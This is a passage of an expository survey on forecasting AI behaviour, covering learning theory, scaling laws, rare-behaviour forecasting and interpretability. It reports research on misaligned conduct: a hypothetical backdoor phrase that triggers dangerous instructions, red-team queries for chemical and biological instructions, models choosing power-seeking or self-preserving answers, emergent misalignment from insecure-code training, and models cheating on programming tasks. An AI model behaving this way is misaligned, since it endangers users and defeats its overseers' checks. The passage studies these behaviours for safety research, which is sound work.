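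Developers can recalibrate a system during use when the correct answers soon become known. The National Academies give the example of a self-driving car, whose predictions of where nearby vehicles will go can be checked within seconds. They also point out that many predictions are not a single label or number. A system that outlines a tumour must express uncertainty about its shape, and researchers have no general method for this.

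### Rare failures and the average

Generalisation bounds and conformal prediction both put an upper limit on how often a system errs on cases like those already sampled. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. The failure adds 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate, far too little to show up in any of these bounds, but someone who discovers the phrase can produce it every time.

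Proofs about neural networks can cover the worst case, but only for small networks and requirements that someone can write as a formula. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, statistical verification suits learned systems better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. These guarantees stop applying when conditions change. Learning theory usually assumes a single, unchanging data distribution, and the National Academies conclude that this assumption inevitably fails in real applications.

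### Networks simple enough to solve

A theory that predicted what a network learns, as well as how often it errs, might help with unfamiliar cases. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that parts of such a theory are emerging. They call it learning mechanics because it describes how training moves the weights, much as physics describes how forces move objects.

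Some of their evidence comes from networks without ReLU or similar functions, so each layer only multiplies and adds. The smallest such network multiplies its input by two weights, whose product *a* should match some strength *s* in the data. If the weights start equal and training takes very small steps, the product changes at the rate 2*a*(*s* − *a*). It hardly moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off at *s*. Starting from 0.001, the product reaches half of *s* after 1.9 units of time if *s* is 2, and after 3.5 if *s* is 1.

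A larger network of this kind therefore learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, each in a fairly sudden step. Andrew Saxe and colleagues derived these curves in 2014, and their experiments matched them. The exact solution requires specially chosen starting weights and simple data. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, but the formula does not give the timing in those networks.

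Another approach is to imagine an infinitely wide network. Its output sums so many units that training can change the result by moving each weight only very slightly. With the usual starting weights, the output then depends almost linearly on the weights, and training reduces to a statistical problem with a known solution. Theorists can calculate the average error on new cases from the architecture and the data. Their predictions closely match experiments on networks in this "lazy" regime. For ordinary networks, the predictions often overestimate how many examples training needs, because units in the lazy regime never learn to detect anything new.

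### How networks learn features

Theorists found a different limit in which the units do change. They scale down the output more strongly as the network widens, so the weights have to move further to compensate. The same effect appears in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and others in which a network of 200 units learns to imitate one with three. With a small output multiplier, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network uses. With a multiplier 300 times larger, they barely moved, although the training error still fell.

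This theory also predicts that if developers scale the network correctly, the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, stays about the same as the network widens. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them for one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the training run.

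### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe built a theory on the fact that many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function. In the two-weight network above, any pair with the right product works equally well. The number of weights therefore overstates how much the data had to determine.

Watanabe replaces the parameter count with a learning coefficient, *λ*, which measures how quickly the range of acceptable settings shrinks as the permitted error falls. If the error from a single weight *w* is *w*², reducing the permitted error a hundredfold shrinks the range tenfold, and *λ* is 1/2. If the error is *w*⁴, the range shrinks only about threefold, and *λ* is 1/4. For a Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings by how well they fit the data, the expected excess loss on new cases is about *λ*/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples.

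Such a learner favours the solution with the lowest value of *n* × loss + *λ* ln *n*. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.1 higher than a complicated one, but *λ* is 1 for the simple solution and 5 for the complicated one. The learner favours the simple solution until it has about 215 examples, then switches to the complicated one. The theory thus predicts sudden changes in what a model has learned.

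In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues looked for similar changes in a very small network during ordinary training. The loss fell in steps while the estimated learning coefficient rose, roughly as expected from the theory. Watanabe's theorems do not strictly cover this experiment, because ordinary training follows one path through the settings rather than weighing them all.

### Doubts about a general theory

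Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory still plays little part in everyday work on neural networks, and that nobody has unified the solvable cases. Anyone can inspect every weight and training example, but the training data are too complicated to describe mathematically.

Others question particular approaches to a theory. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed learning problems in which training produces accurate models, but a large family of generalisation bounds is almost vacuous even when applied only to the functions that training finds. By contrast, Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote both sets of language-model bounds above, has argued that deep learning is less mysterious than it seems and that existing tools such as PAC-Bayes already explain much of its behaviour.

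Learning mechanics would provide only limited assurance even if it succeeded. Simon and colleagues hope it will give AI safety work rigorous foundations, but they aim mainly to predict average, large-scale quantities accurately. Such a theory could predict how the loss falls during training and still fail to predict an individual dangerous reply.

### A theorem about a disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses dangerous behaviour by proposing an AI system, the Predictor, that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data present most texts as claims that somebody made, so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. The researchers call the Predictor disinterested because its training rewards agreement with a fixed body of evidence and ignores what happens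 when people use the predictions. A guardrail uses the Predictor's estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

They define a Predictor as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it would raise the odds of that harm beyond a set limit. Their theorem concerns the chance that training produces one:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in a band. The bands are necessary because training makes accurate networks very common, although they are extremely rare among random ones. Comparing only Predictors with similar losses removes this effect.

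The proof is short. In every band the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all bands is also at most *C* × *R*. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If training can instead multiply the share a billionfold, the bound rises to 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that training does not greatly favour dangerous Predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing would cause it to, because it never receives a signal about consequences. They also argue that *R* is tiny, since serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each error had an independent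 probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They state that the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Assuming so would be unsafe because the same weights produce all 10,000 judgements, so one mistaken belief, for instance that a certain kind of advice is harmless, could cause every error. If one Predictor in a million within a band held such a belief, *R* would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required. Even separately written programs fail together for a similar reason.

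Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice. A search for dangerous Predictors with similar losses could refute the claim that they are rare by finding many, but it could not prove the claim. The researchers' wider safety argument, unlike the theorem, also assumes that a Predictor that drew exactly the right conclusions from its evidence would be safe behind the guardrail. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or hazards that the evidence is too thin to reveal.

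The theorem also does not apply to today's chatbots, because their developers usually train them partly on people's reactions to their answers, and the proposal forbids that kind of signal.

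## Predicting AI models from measured regularities

Theorists cannot yet derive how well a large language model will perform, but since 2020 developers have forecast it by measuring small models and extending the pattern. Hooke's law also began as a regularity in measurements, which physicists explained only later. Because a fitted law is not derived from theory, the best evidence for it is a correct forecast made before anyone knew the result.

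### Loss and computing power

Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how a language model's loss falls as developers use more computation to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they fitted a power law in which the loss is proportional to 1/*C*⁰·⁰⁵⁴, where *C* is the amount of training computation. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.88.

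This formula would eventually bring the loss down to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict every next word of a text. Most later formulas add a floor, *E*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*ᵏ

Here *A* and *k* are constants fitted to small training runs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published values and finds that nearly all fits without a floor give an exponent of about 0.05. It gives an exponent of about 0.154 for the part of the loss above the floor.

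Formulas with and without a floor can fit the same small runs. For example, one run might use 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and reach a loss of 2.70 nats, while another uses ten times as many and reaches 2.40. A formula with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.154 passes through both points, and so does one with no floor and an exponent of 0.051.

| Operations | Loss with a floor of 1.7 | Loss with no floor |
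|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10²¹ (measured) | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 10²² | 2.19 | 2.14 |
| 10²³ | 2.05 | 1.90 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.94 | 1.69 |

The forecasts are close at first but differ by a quarter of a nat at 10²⁴ operations. A third run at 10²² operations would help show which formula to use.

### Two forecasts made in advance

OpenAI used the formula with a floor to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using partial results from it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the forecast as highly accurate. OpenAI published the forecast and the result together.

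Marin, an open project that trains language models, registered in advance a forecast of the final loss for the largest model in its Delphi series. That model has 25 billion weights and took 10²³ operations to train. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which was based on runs that used 300 times less computation.

The accuracy of such a forecast depends heavily on the method used. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on the seven largest Delphi runs. The Delphi team's forecasts were wrong by 0.018 nats on average, but a standard formula fitted to the smaller runs was wrong by 0.149, about eight times as much.

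That standard formula, known as the Chinchilla law, treats a shortage of weights and a shortage of data separately:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The computation is proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. With the best choice, the loss above the floor falls as a power of the computation, with exponent *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This exponent is the 0.154 used above when *a* is 0.34 and *b* is 0.28.

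*Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that links the two shortages, of weights and of data. On 112 high-compute runs left out of the fit, the formula's average error was 0.6%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla law's. The Chinchilla law was least accurate when the balance between weights and data was near the best one, which is where a developer would most want to use it.

### Why two famous laws disagreed

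The two most influential studies of scaling reached contradictory conclusions about how developers should use more computation. According to Kaplan's law, a developer with 100 times as much computation should use about 26 times as many weights and less than four times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced the Chinchilla law, concluded that weights and data should each grow tenfold. Developers who had followed Kaplan's law had trained their models on too little data.

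Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count weights and how to tune the small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning mattered most by far. The researchers trained models with 4 million to 34 million weights, using many random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and kept the best results. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations at each size. It was visible but imprecise with 64, and was accurate only with 256.

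Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. If a developer puts the same small effort into tuning every size, the small models will look worse than they should, and the fitted curve will have the wrong slope. The law describes well-tuned models, so a forecast from it assumes that the large run will be well tuned too.

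### From loss to abilities

Average loss is an indirect guide to whether a model can do what a buyer needs, such as write a correct program or translate a contract. An ability that matters for one token in 100,000 hardly affects the average. If a model's probability of producing the right token in those cases rises from 1% to 90%, its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.000045 nats.

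*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, including multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples. They called these emergent. Their definition, quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), adds that nobody could have predicted the abilities directly by extrapolating from smaller models.

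Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the answers. For example, a test might count a ten-digit sum as correct only if all ten digits are right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability *q*, it gets the sum right with probability *q*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each digit | Sums entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
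| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the ability appeared suddenly, although accuracy on each digit rises steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that any pass mark can have this effect on a score that improves smoothly.

However, some abilities also appear suddenly on a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open language models with copies saved throughout training. For each of five model sizes, it used ten training runs with different random starting weights. In one task, the model read the sequence "1" to "9", followed by the same sequence up to "8", and had to predict the "9".

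The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and never came in some runs of the smaller models. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights. The same pattern held for three further tasks. Two small models of the same size, trained by the same method, could therefore have different abilities. A forecast based on size alone can give only the probability that a model will have the ability.

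The tasks are simple and the models very small, but the result counters the claim that sudden abilities are always an effect of scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all, and that researchers still cannot tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism inside the model.

### Forecasting test scores

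Abilities that improve gradually can also be hard to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined existing data on how task performance changes with loss in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Performance closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Other evidence is more favourable to prediction. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 31 language models and 12 benchmarks in which prediction error and test scores correlated at about −0.95. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits accuracy directly to the training budget, without using loss. When the ratio of data to weights was constant, a formula with two fitted numbers described the results well for models with up to 17 billion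 weights. These findings mostly concern overall scores on established benchmarks, which are easier to forecast than a particular new ability.

Many forecasters first predict loss from computation, then predict accuracy from loss. The Delphi team uses this method to forecast results on tests of knowledge, programming and arithmetic. A small error in the first step can become a large one in the second. If accuracy on a task rises from 10% to 90% along an S-shaped curve while the loss falls by 0.1 nats, underestimating the loss by 0.018 nats gives a forecast of 69% when the true accuracy is 50%. The Delphi team's loss forecasts were unusually good, and their average error was 0.018 nats.

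*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found this weakness when it tested the method on the Delphi models. The curve relating prediction error to accuracy fitted well, but when the researchers left out enough of the larger models, the forecast of prediction error became inaccurate, which made the forecast of accuracy inaccurate too. The method also worked less well for models that had further training after the initial stage, as nearly every chatbot does.

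### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Scaling laws predict the average performance of a model that does not exist yet, but users of an existing model need to know whether it will succeed at a particular task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with a self-driving car whose failures depended on bends in the road. For a language model, someone first has to find which features of a task its failures depend on.

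Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose rating questions by how much they demand of 18 abilities, including logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields, and understanding other people's minds. Each ability has a written scale from 0 to 5 and above. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and checked its ratings against human ratings.

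They then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands gives both a forecast and a reason for it. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand of 4 on the second scale exceeds the model's ability of 2.

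To make precise forecasts, the researchers trained a small statistical program for each model. The program uses the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess to estimate the probability that the model will succeed on a question. They compared it with two methods that use the question's text instead. The scores below are averages across the models, with more weight given to the more accurate models. As with the pneumonia networks, each score is the chance that the method ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

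| Questions to forecast | From demand ratings | From a retrained language model | From numerical codes for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the ratings are no more accurate than those from the retrained language model, although the program that uses the ratings takes seconds to train instead of 300 hours. The ratings are more useful on unfamiliar tasks, especially new benchmarks, where the method based on word codes does no better than guessing. The predicted probabilities also stay fairly close to the actual success rates, differing by about four percentage points on average on new benchmarks.

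Even so, a score of 0.75 means the program ranks a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. It did worse for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, whereas for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version that appeared in *Nature* in 2026, gives an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and a large Llama model. In the 2025 tables, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's ranking score on familiar tasks, not the percentage of forecasts that were correct.

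Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions. A program cannot learn what makes a strong model fail without enough examples of its failures. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports the same gap in a later collection of 19,535 questions. None of the questions reaches level 5 on any scale, and few reach level 4. Current models are much stronger than those in the study, so they probably fail mostly on very hard questions, for which there is the least data.

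The questions also have short answers, while agents carry out long tasks using a "scaffold", the software around a model that gives it tools. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates a coding agent's ability by adding the model's contribution to the scaffold's. For a new combination of model and scaffold, this estimate, made before any testing of the combination, was about as accurate as an estimate based on ten randomly chosen tasks.

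Ability scales predict whether a model can do something, but safety often depends on whether it will. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring these tendencies, or propensities, as well as abilities.

### From a thousand queries to the worst in a million

A developer can test a model on thousands of queries, but users may send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring the probability of a harmful reply instead of recording only whether one occurred. A query that the model nearly always refuses might still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions.

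Jones and colleagues then study how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. They use extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records. The theory describes the few shapes that the tail of a distribution usually approaches. They assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for a transformed version of the probabilities. Under this assumption, −log *p* falls as a power of *n*, where *p* is the probability for the worst query among *n*.

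For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries divided the exponent by 1.5, and each further tenfold increase is assumed to do the same.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

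If a model seemed safe in 1,000 tests, a million queries would then be expected to include one that elicits unsafe behaviour about once in 15 attempts. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest results in the test set.

They tested this on Claude models from 2024, using queries designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability that the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would succeed. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, and 72% were within a factor of ten. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were better, with 86% within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the results, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

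Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, the forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether any query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions from its developer. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one.

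No experiment checked a forecast for a million different queries. Jones and colleagues expect that the line could be extended to billions, but it is fitted to ten points, and extending it assumes that the most dangerous queries belong to the same tail as the rest. The secret phrase in the previous section, which occurs in one prompt in a million and always produces dangerous instructions, would violate that assumption. A test set of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not contain the phrase, and its existence could not be inferred from the ten highest probabilities.

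The method also assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers, but attackers change their approach when it fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar statistics but estimates each query's probability with less computation. Its test also draws both sets of queries from one collection, so it does not address this problem.

### Insecure code and talk of enslaving people

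All these forecasts extend trends that researchers have already measured. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a change in behaviour for which nobody had measured a trend. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure programs, without mentioning the security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave people or giving dangerous advice to someone who was bored. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

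They had found the effect by accident. Before publication, they asked other researchers what they would expect, and the result greatly surprised those researchers. Existing theories of training had not led specialists to foresee it, even though the experiment was cheap and anyone with access to the model could have run it.

A control experiment suggested an explanation. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same programs produced almost no misalignment on other subjects. This fits the idea that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer. Secretly harmful code is more likely to come from a malicious writer than code requested for a security class, so training on secretly harmful code makes the model more likely to write like a malicious writer on every subject.

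Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues offered a second explanation, compatible with the first. They could confine a model's bad advice to one subject only by penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment, which reduced the training loss more efficiently.

Some predictions based on the idea about writers have since proved correct. If the idea is right, other harmful examples should have the same effect, and training on bad medical or financial advice did make models broadly misaligned. Developers should also be able to prevent the effect by changing what an action implies about the writer. Anthropic tested this in late 2025 with models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had also become misaligned in other ways. When Anthropic told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, they still cheated,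 but most of the wider misalignment disappeared.

These predictions give the direction of a change but not its size. After training on the same insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20% of the time and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only about 5%, and neither explanation would have predicted those rates. A developer can use the explanations to decide which training data to suspect, but still has to measure the result. Some researchers try to forecast the size of the effect from a model's internal activity.

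### When to trust a law outside its range

A forecaster can test an extrapolation before relying on it. To predict a training run 300 times larger than any so far, they can hold out the largest existing runs, fit the scaling law to runs at least 300 times smaller, and compare the forecast with the held-out results. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking held-out runs this way because a consistent drift in the errors can show that the law's slope or floor is changing.

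Forecasts also become less certain as the predicted run gets larger than the measured ones. An error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the forecast loss above the floor by about 2% for a run ten times larger, and by 7% for one 1,000 times larger. Many combinations of floor and exponent may fit the small runs almost equally well, so the best fit can look more certain than it is. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a way to calculate the highest loss that any nearly equivalent fit would predict. If that loss is acceptable, the developer does not need to know which fit is right.

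Sometimes the laws can be used to find a limit on their own predictions. Kaplan and colleagues had one law relating loss to computation and another relating loss to data. Far beyond their experiments, the two laws contradicted each other, because the computation law predicted a lower loss than the data law did for the amount of data involved. Kaplan and colleagues expected their predictions to fail by that point at the latest, but small changes in the exponents moved the estimated point a long way.

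Most limits come without such a warning, because they result from a change in the system or its use. New training data or a new training method can move the whole curve. This is a smaller problem for a developer forecasting the loss of the next model in a series, who can keep the data and method the same. The loss is also an average over a huge number of tokens, so no single surprise affects it much. A forecast of one dangerous behaviour does not benefit from this averaging, and a long record of accurate loss forecasts does not make it more credible. If a developer estimates a model's worst-case risk from 1,000 queries and then trains it on another 6,000 examples, the estimate applies only to the model before that training.

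## Predicting behaviour from a model's internal workings

The forecasts in the previous section extrapolated from past measurements without requiring knowledge of how a model produces its answers. An engineer with a radio's circuit diagram can work out which station it will receive at a dial setting nobody has tried. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want something closer to that diagram for a neural network. They study the network's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to find an algorithm that people can follow. If the network really uses that algorithm, people should be able to use it to predict the network's behaviour on untested inputs.

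### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

The method works best on very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Its single attention layer gives each number a share of attention and mixes information from the four in those proportions. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and on average the copies were right for 99.92% of inputs.

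To find the mechanism, the researchers separated the calculation into three paths. The first determines how much attention each number in the input receives. Because the weights are fixed, they could write this path out as a 64 by 64 table of scores, with a row for each possible last number in the input and a column for each number that could receive attention. The rows were almost identical, and in each row the scores rose steadily with the size of the number. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one.

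The second path turns attention into scores for the 64 possible answers. When the network attends fully to a number, that number scores about 22 points higher than the other answers. The third path carries the last number straight to the output and has little effect. The network therefore attends mainly to the largest number and copies it.

These average figures are enough to predict how the network will handle particular inputs.

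| Input | Attention on the 50 | Lead of 50 over the next-largest number |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 45, 45, 45 | 99% | 21 points |
| 12, 50, 49, 3 | 77% | 12 points |
| 50, 49, 49, 49 | 53% | 1.5 points |

The third path adds scores that average about 2.5 points in size, which could overturn a lead of 1.5 but not one of 12. Mistakes should therefore be most common when the largest number appears once, beside several copies of the number just below it. Copying is also unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but this matters only if all four numbers in an input are that small, which happens about once in 7,000 inputs. Anyone could refute these predictions by running the network and finding that the errors occur mostly on other inputs.

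The mechanism also implies that the order of the numbers should hardly matter. Gross and colleagues tested this by deleting the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They had worked out the mechanism on one network, and their measurements of the other copies agreed with it.

### Turning the mechanism into a proof

The network has only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all, but each extra number in the input would multiply that total by 64. The researchers used the mechanism to find shorter proofs. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower limit on a network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the limit holds for any network of this design. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

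| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers and the third path | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder treatment of linked quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 95.3% proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. One example is the input 3, 20, 50, 7. If the network answers 50 for all the simpler inputs that have 50 as the largest number, 7 in last place and only one other number from the list, it must also answer 50 for the full input.

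The 70.2% proof uses more of the mechanism. Numbers far below the largest receive very little attention, so the program assumes the most harmful of them is present instead of checking each one. The last row shows the effect of letting one quantity take different values in two parts of the same sum within a proof, which is also the weakness of interval arithmetic.

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The proved figure falls because the shorter proofs have to assume the worst about whatever the researchers could not explain briefly. Some proofs replaced the attention table with its main pattern, and these gave higher limits for networks where that pattern was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade an explanation, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter limit from a shorter proof.

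The remainder after the main pattern is removed looks like noise, and it is the chief obstacle to proofs about larger networks. The attention table is a product of several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing. In the real network the errors mostly do not build up, but the researchers knew no short argument for why. More layers would make the problem much worse. If each of 50 layers could enlarge an error by 10%, the worst case would be more than a hundred times the original error.

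### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has pursued this idea. In 2022, its researchers proposed that anyone making an estimate should presume two quantities are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied the idea to small transformers with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token on random strings of a given kind, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods could use only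 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to observe most of these tokens even once.

One of their methods splits the model's final activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sampled inputs. Suppose a rare token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is that large once in 1,000 runs. In 65,536 runs, each part will be large about 66 times, but they will probably never both be large in the same run. The method pairs every first part with every second part from these runs, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. About 66 × 66 of these pairs produce the token, so the method estimates its probability at about one in a million.

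This method still runs the model on random inputs, but it can estimate the probability of an output that none of those inputs produced. It assumes that the two parts are independent, which a lack of correlation does not guarantee. A hidden dependence between them, like the one between separately written programs, would make the estimate wrong.

Wu and Hilton compared estimates from activations with importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token likely and then corrects for having chosen them. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than it really is, the input counts as a thousandth of a case. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. But importance sampling needs to find at least one input that produces the token, and a secret phrase like the one in earlier examples could defeat the search. Wu and Hilton are still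 interested in estimates from activations because these might work where the search fails, although their experiments do not show that they would.

Later researchers have continued in both directions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats a rare output as a region in the space of activations and estimates how often an input's activation falls inside it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues returned to sampling but used activations to guide it. As the model writes many replies, their method repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished ones whose activations suggest that the rare event is coming, and reweights the replies to keep the estimate unbiased. On safety-related tasks, including some with large modern models, it was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. It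 is useful for measuring a known danger, but someone still has to specify the event and the mix of inputs.

### Mechanisms in large models

Researchers have found parts of mechanisms in commercial models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced much of the drop to features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

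This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the wrong answers. It explains much less than a circuit diagram would, because it covers only one behaviour on one set of questions, and the remaining 7% of answers were still wrong.

Extending such work to whole conversations is laborious. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few features. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations to interpret, and many concern only grammar or particular words. Averaging the activations over a whole reply helps. In one test, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. Without averaging, the strongest features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong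 answers to number puzzles.

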